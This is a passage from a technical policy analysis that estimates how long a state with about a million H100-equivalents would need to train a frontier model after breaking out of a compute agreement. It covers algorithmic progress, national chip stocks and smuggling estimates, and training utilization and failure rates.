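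More recent figures fit the same pattern. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million). It divided its computation that year about equally between research and serving users. At 40% utilization, half of those chips would do 1.1×10^28 FLOP in a year, about eleven times the figure for Astra. Based on press reports, Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 spending at $4.1 billion on computation for training and research and about $2.7 billion on serving its models.

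If the illustrative state had to repeat all of this research, and its final run made up a tenth of the total, it would need 5×10^28 FLOP, which would occupy its half a million chips for almost eight years. Very few states would have to repeat it all, because a company's research budget covers several models and products, and much of it goes on finding out which methods work. A follower can learn some of this from publications, rumours and the behaviour of the leader's models. MiniMax's higher share is what one would expect of a follower, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to be conclusive.

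Skipping the experiments would make the final run riskier. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, calls them essential before a long and costly run. According to the same article, Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, despite its record amount of pretraining data, and some observers blame weaker algorithms. A state that had to abandon its first attempt halfway and start again would lose 145 days, plus the time it took to find the fault.

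### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less computation, through better model designs, data and training methods. Analysts usually express it as a yearly factor. At a factor of three, a model that takes 3×10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^26 FLOP a year from now.

One way to measure the factor is to compare models of different ages and sizes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) in effect fits this equation to their scores:

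capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b is the contribution of the algorithms, which rises by Δb each year. A developer can use that rise to get a better model, or can keep capability constant and divide the computation by e^(Δb/k). With k taken from Meta's first LLaMA models, the paper's estimates are k = 0.18 and Δb = 0.30, which give a yearly gain of about 5 times (95% interval 2 to 10). The LLaMA 2 models give about 4 times (1 to 10), where a factor of 1 would mean no progress. A second version of the calculation gave 8 and 4 times, respectively.

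Estimates over a longer period are lower. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate by Ho and colleagues of a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times a year. It also cites Whitfill, who argues that the true gain may be ten times smaller, or 2 times a year, because the models that used the most computation also tended to have the best algorithms.

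Progress has probably sped up since those measurements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This improvement in ability does not convert directly into a saving in FLOP. Nesov guesses that new pretraining methods that became available in 2026 reduce the FLOP needed by a factor of about three. Kaplan says that algorithms now drive most of the growth in capability, and that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 FLOP in one run.

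It is less clear that a state with a fixed chip stock could keep up this pace. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI itself, but puts AI's share below half because Anthropic also had more chips for experiments. In Tadepalli's model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. If a state used AI to quadruple its research labour without adding research chips, the model implies that its software progress would be only 2.1 times as fast.

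### Gains that appear only at large scale

Many new methods save a different proportion of computation in large runs than in small ones, but using a single yearly factor means assuming that the proportion is the same in every run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a run of 10^20 FLOP and by 4 times in a run of 10^25 FLOP.

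Researchers have not settled how much of the measured progress is of this kind. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that none of it is, for lack of data to test this. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests it by training older and newer kinds of language model at several scales. It finds that the measured rate depends on which old algorithm is used as the baseline. It also finds that several improvements together can save less computation than multiplying their separate effects would suggest, which is a reason to distrust large totals built up from small experiments.

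The illustrative state's run is so large that it should get the full benefit of any method that already works at the frontier. But if a compute cap has allowed only small experiments for some years, researchers may have found few new methods of that kind. Epoch AI points out that testing whether an algorithm scales well often takes a lot of computation. A strict cap could therefore lower the yearly factor, and a state that relied on untested methods could find that they fail in a run of 5×10^27 FLOP.

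### Frozen and moving frontiers

Suppose an agreement stops all frontier training, and the state wants a model as good as the best one that existed on that day. Algorithmic research continues and cuts the computation needed by a factor of three each year. The target falls from 5×10^27 FLOP to 1.7×10^27 after one year and 5.6×10^26 after two. The run time falls from 289 days to 96 and then 32. Breakout time falls more slowly, from 439 days to 246 and then 182, because the 150 days of preparation and finishing work stay the same.

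Progress at this rate could also let the state finish sooner by delaying its run. A day's delay shortens the run by more than a day only if the run would otherwise take more than 332 days (365 ÷ ln 3), so in the illustrative case the state should start as soon as the cluster is ready. If the target were 10^28 FLOP, an immediate run would take 579 days. The state would finish 62 days sooner by waiting about 184 days and then training for 332.

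If the frontier is still advancing, the state's position gets worse each year instead of better. The frontier could still be advancing because the rival never joined the agreement, or because it resumed training when the state broke out. The table gives run times for a state that starts now, in one year or in two, and aims to match the frontier on the day it starts.

| Frontier | Now | One year | Two years |
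|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, and the state's methods improve threefold a year | 289 days | 96 days | 32 days |
| The rival's methods improve threefold a year, and the state cannot copy them | 289 days | 868 days | 2,604 days |
| The rival's runs grow fivefold a year, and the state has equally good methods | 289 days | 1,447 days | 7,234 days |

If the frontier kept moving, the model would also be out of date by the time the run ended. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, scored 174 on Epoch AI's capability index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The previous record was Astra's 169. By then Anthropic already had a better, unreleased model, which scored 186.3 on the company's own version of the index, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. An agreement that froze the frontier would therefore have to specify whether it meant released or internal models.

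These distinctions also affect how much the Anthropic disclosure matters. backslashN called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computation. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computation the more dangerous capabilities require. He thinks that even with the new methods, a model as good as the first Fable 5 would take about 10^26 FLOP, and one as good as Fable 5.2 would take more. The illustrative state could do 10^26 FLOP in six days, so for a state of that size the two views differ by only days or weeks. The difference would matter far more to a state with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which would need 289 days to do 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilization, even using all of them.

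A state that already has the weights of a strong model needs less computation. Suppose it only has to post-train a model that took 5×10^27 FLOP to pretrain. If post-training took 1% to 30% as much computation as pretraining, the range Epoch AI assumed for the o-series, the run would last between 3 and 87 days at 40% utilization, and somewhat longer in practice. A state without the weights might still distil the model, which means training its own model on the stronger one's outputs. Denain and Wu note that Anthropic accused MiniMax of doing this with more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. A distilled model's FLOP count excludes the computation used to make the model it copied, so it is a poor guide to what a state would need if it had nothing to copy.

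## How many chips a state has, and how many it could use

Analysts can estimate a large country's chip stock to within a factor of about two, using sales figures, trade records and satellite images. The share available for training is harder to estimate because it depends partly on which services the government is willing to switch off.

### Converting different chips into H100-equivalents

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database of accelerator sales since 2022, calculates H100-equivalents by comparing chips' rated speeds in 8-bit arithmetic. Comparing 16-bit speeds usually gives a similar ratio, because most chips slow by about the same factor when they use 16-bit numbers.

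The ratios below come from Epoch AI's data and from *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026).

| Chip | Maker | H100-equivalents per chip |
|---|---|---|
| B200 and B300 | Nvidia | 2.5 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 |
| MI300X | AMD | 1.32 |
| H100 and H200 | Nvidia | 1 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 0.76 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.67 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 0.35 |
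| A100 | Nvidia | 0.32 |
| H20 | Nvidia | 0.15 |

A plain count of chips can therefore be misleading. China legally imported about 1.5 million H20s, a slow chip that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls, but together they amount to only 220,000 H100-equivalents.

The conversion uses rated speeds, so it misses other differences between chips. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents for users grew 4.6-fold while rated speed grew only 2.6-fold, so H100-equivalents understate how much newer chips have improved at serving models. An A100's value also depends on the number format, because its 8-bit rating applies only to whole numbers. In a training run that used 8-bit decimal numbers, an A100 would have to work in 16-bit at half the speed, and would be worth 0.16 of an H100 instead of 0.32.

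### Four ways of counting

Most makers do not disclose how many accelerators they sell, so analysts work backwards from revenue. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) explains how Epoch AI does this. AMD, for example, reports a single revenue figure for its data centre business, which also sells ordinary server processors. Epoch AI estimates the accelerators' share of that revenue, divides it among the different models, and then divides by the price of each. An MI300X costs $10,000 to $15,000, so $1 billion of MI300X revenue implies 67,000 to 100,000 chips. For Amazon, Epoch AI starts from data centres instead. It takes the roughly 1.3 million Trainium2 chips at two campuses to be about half of all those deployed, and so estimates a total of 2.5 million. Most of its 90% intervals run from about two-thirds of the estimate to 1.5 times the estimate.

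Sales figures show how many chips the world has bought, but not where they went. Customs records can help, although World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain* points out that trade codes do not distinguish accelerators from ordinary processors. Many chips also cross borders inside servers or other products. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimates that the United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips. Its factories make about 10% and its reported chip imports add only 3%, which leaves about half of its consumption unexplained. Two countries' records of the same trade can also differ. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

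Company records can be more exact, but each covers only part of the market. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia's own inventory of Megaspeed's sites found the equivalent of about 86,000, and the records don't show where the remaining chips, roughly 50,000, are.

Analysts can also count data centres one at a time from satellite images and power data. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing capacity. An earlier survey, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), covered only 10–20% of world capacity. It placed 75% of the capacity it covered in the United States and 15% in China, but shares from such a small sample depend heavily on which sites the researchers found. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch AI's figures for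 Chinese clusters as lower bounds, because they include only verified systems.

### Counting the chips at Horinger

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is probably one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye estimated how many chips it contains without a count from Huawei. Satellite images show three groups of nearly identical buildings. One group has few cooling towers, so it is unlikely to house powerful AI chips, which produce a lot of heat. That left four buildings, which Cottier and Bye estimated could supply 286 megawatts to computing equipment, based on the type, size and number of the buildings' cooling units.

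Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* assumes that 76% of the racks in the four buildings are occupied, the rate reported for the surrounding district. This reduces the 286 megawatts to about 216. Excluding one building that had not yet opened leaves 170 megawatts. The evidence that the other three are operating includes coloured smears around their cooling fans in satellite images, caused by the moving blades.

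To work out which chips were inside, the researchers looked at what Huawei was selling four months before each building opened. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 Ascend 910Bs. With the ratios in the table:

(105,000 × 0.76) + (8,000 × 0.35) = 82,600 H100-equivalents

The published estimate, from unrounded inputs, is 81,000, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. If all four buildings were full and running the same mix of chips, the site would have about 136,000. If analysts make the same wrong assumption about occupancy or operation at every site, the errors do not cancel out when they add the sites up.

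At 40% utilization, Horinger alone would take 1,786 days to do 5×10^27 FLOP, or between 1,026 and 4,019 days across the interval. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has around 1.1 million H100-equivalents. This is about 14 times Horinger's capacity and slightly more than the illustrative state's whole stock.

### The world total and national shares

In January 2026 Epoch AI's database passed 15 million H100-equivalents (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). In April, Epoch AI described 660,000 H100-equivalents as roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. The January figure was a minimum and may have left out the latest sales.

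The new capacity that chipmakers deliver each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. In 2023 it grew about sixfold. Growth may still be slowing, but Epoch AI suggests this could be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips by July 2026. If the total stock grows 2.6-fold in 2026, the rate in Li's comparison, it will reach 39 to 57 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year.

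Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the computing capacity delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that the Chinese share includes chips China makes itself. The illustrative state's million H100-equivalents would have been 5–7% of the world's stock at the end of 2025, and fewer than OpenAI was using.

### How many chips China has

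Estimates of China's own production differ mainly over Huawei, its largest maker of AI chips. The highest figures are in SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*. You and colleagues compare them with others for 2025:

| Estimate for 2025 | 910B chips | 910C chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 550,000 |
| You and colleagues | 200,000 | 600,000 | 530,000 |
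| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 390,000 |
| Bloomberg | not given | 300,000 | 230,000 (910C only) |
| US Commerce Department | 200,000 of both types | | 70,000–150,000 |

Bernstein, an investment research firm, counts 13% fewer chips than SemiAnalysis and 29% fewer H100-equivalents. The second gap is larger because Bernstein thinks more of the chips were the weaker 910B. You et al. give more weight to SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed. They suggest the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China's supply chain. Huawei had been importing memory, as well as processor dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

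The imports are a mixture of legal and smuggled chips. Adding them to Huawei's output gives a rough total for the end of 2025:

| Source | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Huawei chips, 2024–25 | 710,000 |
| Nvidia A800s and H800s, 2022–23 | 155,000 |
| Nvidia H20s, 2024–25 | 220,000 |
| Smuggled chips, 2024–25 | 660,000 |
| Total | about 1.75 million |

This leaves out chips from smaller Chinese makers and Nvidia chips that China bought before the controls. If smuggled chips were about a third of China's total, as Epoch AI states, the total was roughly 2 million. Ten percent of the world's stock would be 1.5 to 2.2 million. These figures rely on some of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

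The number of smuggled chips is the least certain part of the estimate. Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. It first counted the chips that indictments and journalists said had been diverted, then adjusted for false reports and undetected cases, assuming that between 10% and 80% of diverted chips are discovered. It also multiplied the number of black-market sellers by their likely sales. Together, the two estimates give a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk, a newsletter, had estimated 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million), building on work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Epoch AI's second estimate uses the same think tank's method, so its result and ChinaTalk's are not independent. The mismatch in the Malaysian trade data is a more independent check, but it covers only one route. At the prices alleged in the largest indictment, $3 billion would buy about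 170,000 H100-equivalents.

If the other rows in the table are right, the interval for smuggled chips alone means China could have between 1.4 and 2.7 million chips in total. If half of them were available and ran at 40% utilization, the training run would take 210 days with the lower total and 108 days with the higher one.

The stock has grown since then. Cottier and Bye use estimates that Huawei had sold 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026, or about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing capacity as Nvidia. Legal imports could therefore add more capacity than domestic production. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that three million imported H200s would give China more capacity than it could make until 2028 or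 2029.

These figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A state could use rented chips before breaking out, and might keep serving some of its customers on them for a while afterwards. But the owners or their governments could cut off access, so planning a 289-day training run around rented chips would be unsafe.

Official totals for computing power are a poor check because they are often given in exaflops, or 10^18 operations per second, without enough detail to convert them to H100-equivalents. Horinger could correctly report 80 exaflops in 16-bit arithmetic or 160 in 8-bit. Chipmakers sometimes double the figure again by quoting a speed that chips reach only when half the numbers in certain calculations are zero. A reported 1,000 exaflops could therefore mean a million H100-equivalents, half a million or a quarter of a million. A national total may also include ordinary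 processors or data centres that are not yet full.

Press reports have the same problem. AI Newspaper Today's *China Powers Up First 10,000-Chip AI Supercluster* rates a cluster of Huawei chips at 11 exaflops and compares it to 1,400 Nvidia servers, which would hold 11,200 H100s. If the chips are 910Cs, their ratings add up to about 8 exaflops at 16-bit precision or 16 exaflops at 8-bit, and the cluster is equivalent to only 7,600 H100s.

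### Location, ownership and control

The 72% figure for the United States is based on where chips are located. By coincidence, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own almost the same share of the world's stock, 71%, but some of their data centres are in other countries. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026), the companies that train frontier models mostly do not own the chips they use. OpenAI, for example, mostly rents its chips on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

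The same distinction applies to the rest of the AI industry. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 elements. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are active in nine of them, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Four take place in Vietnam, where locally headquartered companies are active in only one. Liu and Turobov warn that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough to establish government control.

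Suppose a state has a million H100-equivalents on its territory, including 200,000 owned by foreign cloud companies, and its own firms have another 150,000 abroad. It has 1,000,000 by location and 950,000 by ownership. Its government could most easily take over the 800,000 that are both at home and domestically owned. It could also seize the foreign companies' chips, but it might lose the engineers, spare parts and software that keep them working. It would probably lose access to the chips abroad once the host governments learned what it was doing. The illustrative case assumes that the state controls all million chips on its territory.

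### Running, stored and uninstalled chips

Epoch AI's sales database counts chips once makers have delivered them, whether or not they are running. The Horinger estimate assumes a four-month lag between sale and use. If the stock grows 2.6-fold a year, the total four months ago was 1 ÷ 2.6^(1/3), or 73%, of today's, and the other 27% would still be waiting for installation. Once deliveries stopped, the state could install these chips in about four months, provided it had buildings and power for all of them.

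Other chips are in storage for political or commercial reasons. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to mainland China. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. The stored chips equal about a third of China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. An estimate based on Nvidia's sales would include them, but one based on satellite images of data centres would not.

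A state can quickly move running chips to a training run, but this usually interrupts other work. It can avoid that by using stored chips, which it has to install first. For Horinger, Epoch AI allows three months to fit out a building with servers after construction ends. Cluster preparation takes 120 days in the illustrative case, so stored chips could be ready for the start of the run if a suitable building already existed. Otherwise, the state would have to start the run without them.

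### How large the available share could be

Serving users is probably the largest competing use of a state's chips. If the state's companies split their computation evenly between research and serving users, as OpenAI did in 2025, the state could free half its running chips by stopping only research. Taking chips from serving users as well may become harder over time, because demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it (Sevilla 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*).

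Owners have already committed some large clusters to running models. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reportedly plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia to run models rather than train them (Channel Insider, *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center*, 2026). Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each chip is equivalent to about 0.49 of an H100, so the cluster would have about 78,000 H100-equivalents, nearly as many as Horinger has now. A government could override DeepSeek's plans and cancel other companies' contracts, though this would hurt the economy. It would be more reluctant to take chips from its armed forces and intelligence agencies, especially if it expected breakout to cause a crisis.

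Age only slightly reduces the share of chips a state could use at present. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, but the Nvidia and Google chips it records for 2022 and 2023 come to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Even if all of these had been retired, the world's stock at the end of 2025 would have been 7–10% smaller. The effect would grow during a long agreement that stopped the state from buying replacements. If 5% of the chips failed permanently each year (an invented rate), 77% would remain after five years. Temporary failures during the training run are counted under utilization.

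Other chips may be too scattered to help. The illustrative state needs half a million H100-equivalents for its run, which would fill between six and seven data centres the size of Horinger. Whether large sites can work together depends on the networks between them, but very small groups of chips are unlikely to be worth connecting. Many smuggled chips may be in such groups, since one seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time.

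Old or scattered chips can still serve users, so these categories should not all be subtracted from the stock one after another. Suppose that 30% of a state's chips are unsuitable for training and that essential services need 50%. If the services run entirely on chips suitable for training, only 20% of the stock is left for training. If the state first moves services onto the unsuitable chips, they need only another 20% from the rest, which leaves 50%. H20s would be useful for this because their memory is fast relative to their rated computing speed, which makes them better suited to serving models than to training them.

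The table shows the illustrative run at three available shares. Breakout time includes the same 150 days of preparation and finishing work as before.

| Available share | What it could mean | Run time | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Services stay on the chips best suited to training | 723 days | 873 days |
| 50% | Services move to less suitable chips where possible | 289 days | 439 days |
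| 80% | Most services stop, apart from military and other essential ones | 181 days | 331 days |

Losing chips changes the run time more than gaining the same number does. Going from 50% of the chips to 20% adds 434 days, while going from 50% to 80% saves 108.

A state could also change the share during the run. It might use 20% of its chips for the first 100 days, leaving most services untouched, and then increase the share to 80%, perhaps because other governments had noticed. If the training run could use the extra chips immediately, it would finish on day 256, earlier than a run that used 50% throughout. Other governments would have 156 days after the increase before training ended, plus the time for finishing work.

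## How much of the chips' rated speed a training run achieves

We assume that each chip in the illustrative run does useful work at 40% of its rated speed, averaged over 289 days. Published accounts of real runs imply figures from about 14% to about 50%. These figures vary partly because the models and machines differ, and partly because companies measure different things.

### Three measures of utilization

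Engineers usually report model FLOP utilization (MFU):

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) ÷ rated FLOP per second

FLOP per token is roughly six times the number of active parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, adds a term for attention, the part of a model that relates each token to the others, because attention needs more computation as the text gets longer. MFU counts only the arithmetic that the model requires. Some developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them later, and MFU excludes this repeated work.

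Monitoring software often shows a different figure, also called "GPU utilization", which is the share of time a chip is busy. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a median of about 52% for Microsoft's clusters, but this does not mean the chips reached 52% of their rated speed. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) explains that a chip slowed by its own memory can look busy while its MFU falls.

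Goodput is the share of calendar time that a run spends on steps that contribute to the finished model. It excludes stoppages, restarts and work that the developer has to repeat. The utilization in the breakout formula combines all three measures:

utilization = goodput × share of training time the chips are busy × speed while busy, as a fraction of the rating

Multiplying the last two terms gives MFU. For example, a run with 90% goodput, whose chips are busy 80% of the time and reach 55% of their rated speed while busy, has an MFU of 44% and a utilization of about 40%. An analyst who mistakenly used 80% as the utilization would estimate 145 days for the illustrative run instead of 289.

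The AI company Reflection pretrained its Beam model on 6,144 Nvidia GB300s for 21.9 days. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an average MFU of 18% and a goodput of 77%, which multiply to a utilization of about 14%. An estimate from the model's size and training data is similar. With 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, or 13% of what the chips could have done at their rated speed in that time. Reflection also used the cluster for other purposes for 1.7 of the 21.9 days.

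Reported MFU can be wrong because it depends on software correctly calculating the FLOP per token for each model design. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes two such errors in Megatron-LM, a widely used training program. One inflated the FLOP count of a mixture-of-experts model about threefold, and the corrected MFU was 18%. In the other case, the program reported an MFU of 24.5% when hardware counters showed 15.6%.

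### Where the speed goes

In each training step, the chips process a batch of data, combine their results and update the weights.

Part of the loss occurs inside each chip, where the memory cannot supply numbers as fast as the arithmetic units can use them. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate that an H100 working with 8-bit numbers must do about 299 multiplications and additions per byte it moves to keep its arithmetic units from waiting. Multiplying two square grids of numbers meets this condition if each side is at least 896 numbers long. Spreading a model over more chips leaves each chip with smaller grids, so its arithmetic units are more likely to wait.

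Chips also wait for each other's results. In Beam's cluster, a chip could send data about 18 times faster to chips in its own rack than to chips in other racks. Engineers therefore keep the heaviest traffic within a rack and try to do the rest while the chips are calculating. *HyperParallel-FSDP* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this on 16 Huawei processors. The software cut the time spent waiting for communication from 25% of each step to 10%, and the whole step from 3.7 seconds to 2.6. Poor placement can lose much more time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* warns that assigning a 512-GPU job to machines at random can make it two to three times slower. Links between distant sites are even slower than those between racks.

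Large models often need a pipeline, in which each group of chips holds some of the layers and passes its results to the next group. The later groups have nothing to do when a batch starts, and the earlier ones have nothing to do when it ends. With p groups and a batch cut into n pieces:

idle share = (p − 1) ÷ (p − 1 + n)

With eight groups and 16 pieces, the idle share is 7 ÷ 23, or 30%. *Pangu Ultra* (2025) reports that Huawei's engineers began with about this loss when training a 135-billion-parameter model. They then gave each group six smaller, separate sections of the model instead of one large one, which has the same effect as raising n to 96, and the idle share fell to 6.8%. Adding chips usually raises the idle share, because a bigger cluster trains more copies of the model side by side and each copy gets fewer pieces of the batch.

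Every step also has to wait for the slowest chip. In a mixture-of-experts model, some experts (the separate blocks of parameters) receive more tokens than others, so the chips that hold them finish late, as *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes. Faulty hardware also makes chips finish late. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that one slow GPU could hold back thousands of others.

Some causes of lost speed are hard to guess. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang et al., 2025) describes training models on up to 8,192 Huawei Ascend chips. The training used many very short operations, which triggered a power-saving mode that slowed the chips. Changing the power setting raised throughput by 25–30% on 4,096 chips. Keeping background programs away from the training processes gained another 10–15% on large clusters. A team new to its hardware would probably start with several such faults.

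### Failures, restarts and checkpoints

One broken chip can stop an entire run. Developers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and everything else needed to resume. After a failure they go back to the latest checkpoint and lose the work done since. On average a failure comes halfway between two checkpoints, so:

goodput ≈ 1 − (restart time + half the checkpoint interval) ÷ time between failures

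With a failure every three hours, ten-minute restarts and a checkpoint every 30 minutes, goodput is 86%.

Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, 47 of them planned. The other 419 came about once every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused 78% of them. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) notes that Meta still kept the run training more than 90% of the time. Earlier runs could lose much more time. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) mentions one that should have taken about 25 days at its measured MFU but took about 57.

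Beam's run restarted 103 times, or once every 4.7 hours, on far fewer chips than Llama's. Training typically resumed after 9.7 minutes but took another 50 minutes to return to 95% of its normal speed, and 19 times it crashed again before it had fully recovered. These slow periods lowered the average MFU to 18%, from 21% at full speed. Reflection relaunched the run for the last fifth of the steps with all the fixes it had accumulated, and goodput rose from 73% to 92%. A 289-day run leaves much more time to benefit from such fixes.

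A frontier training run also needs many more chips. If half a million H100s failed at Llama's rate per chip, there would be a failure every six minutes. If the state instead had 200,000 GB300s, which have about the same total rated speed, there would be a failure every nine minutes at Beam's rate. Both intervals are shorter than Beam's typical restart, so a run that stopped completely for every failure would make almost no progress.

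Failures may not rise in proportion to chip count. *TrainMover* (2024) cites Meta's figures of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job and 2.7 hours for the 16,000-GPU Llama run, so a job with about 16 times as many chips failed only about three times as often. Extending that trend to half a million chips gives a failure about every 42 minutes, which is still too often for a run like Beam's to get back to full speed. The state would need a system that replaced broken machines while the rest kept training. ByteDance's ByteRobust kept a 9,600-GPU run training 97% of the time over three months, but the state's run would use about fifty times as many chips.

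Replacing machines quickly also requires spares. Reflection trained on 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and used the other eight for work it could interrupt. If the illustrative state did the same, about 444,000 of its 500,000 chips would be training at any time, and the run would take 325 days.

### Measured values

| Run | Chips | MFU | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 16,384 H100s | 38–43% | over 90% |
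| Pangu Ultra (2025) | 8,192 Ascends | over 52% | not given |
| Pangu Ultra MoE (2025) | about 6,000 Ascends | 30% | not given |
| Beam (2026) | 6,144 GB300s | 18% | 77% |

The first two models are dense, so they use all their parameters for every token. The other two are mixtures of experts, which do less arithmetic for the amount of data they move. Huawei's first attempt at training Pangu Ultra MoE, on 4,000 chips, reached only 18.9%. H100s may do better, since *Dion3* (2026) takes 40% as typical for large mixture-of-experts models on them. Small models can also have low MFU. *Mecellem Models* (2026) reports about 19–21% for models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters trained on up to 400 H100s.

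Huawei's chips do not seem to achieve a smaller fraction of their rating than Nvidia's, although their rating is lower. Sun and colleagues raised MFU from 36% to 48% for a small dense model on 128 Ascend processors, in a test of 1,000 steps rather than a production run. *AscSpMM* (2026) gives the Ascend 910B3 a 16-bit rating of 313 trillion FLOP per second, almost the same as that of Nvidia's older A100.

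A newer chip can have a lower MFU and still do more useful computation per second. At 18% of its 16-bit rating, a GB300 does 405 trillion useful FLOP per second, slightly more than an H100 at 40%. But counting the GB300 as about 2.5 H100-equivalents in a breakout estimate already includes its higher rated speed, so the estimate has to use the 18% MFU for that chip.

Later stages of training tend to be less efficient. Beam's MFU fell to 13.7% when Reflection trained it on texts of 32,000 tokens, and to 7.7% at 512,000. These figures exclude the arithmetic for attention, which is substantial in long texts, so the actual drop in efficiency was smaller. If 80% of the illustrative state's FLOP ran at 40% utilization and the remaining 20%, for reinforcement learning, ran at 15%, the average utilization would be 30%.

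The table shows the illustrative run at four levels of utilization. The last column adds the usual 150 days of preparation and finishing work.

| Utilization | Run time | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 579 days | 729 days |
| 30% | 386 days | 536 days |
| 40% | 289 days | 439 days |
| 50% | 231 days | 381 days |

With 90% goodput, a utilization of 40% requires an MFU of 44%. Neither mixture-of-experts run in the earlier table came close to that MFU, so 40% utilization looks optimistic for a model of this kind trained with 16-bit numbers. 30% may be more realistic. The leading American companies do not publish their figures and may do better. At Beam's 14%, the run would take 827 days.

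### Number formats

Computers can store a number in 16, 8 or 4 bits. Using fewer bits lets a chip do more operations per second and move less data, but it also makes rounding errors larger, which can spoil the training. Reflection used mainly 16-bit numbers for Beam, with 32 bits for the most sensitive calculations.

An H100 that does 396 trillion useful FLOP per second achieves 40% of its 16-bit rating but only 20% of its 8-bit rating. If a chip's 4-bit rating is four times its 16-bit rating, 40% of the 16-bit rating is only 10% of the 4-bit rating. An analyst who mistakenly applied that 10% to the 16-bit rating would estimate that the illustrative run takes 1,157 days.

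Training in 8-bit numbers usually cuts training time by less than half. If matrix multiplication takes 70% of each step and 8-bit arithmetic halves that part, each step takes 65% as long, and the 289-day run takes 188 days. This assumes that the lower precision does not harm the model.

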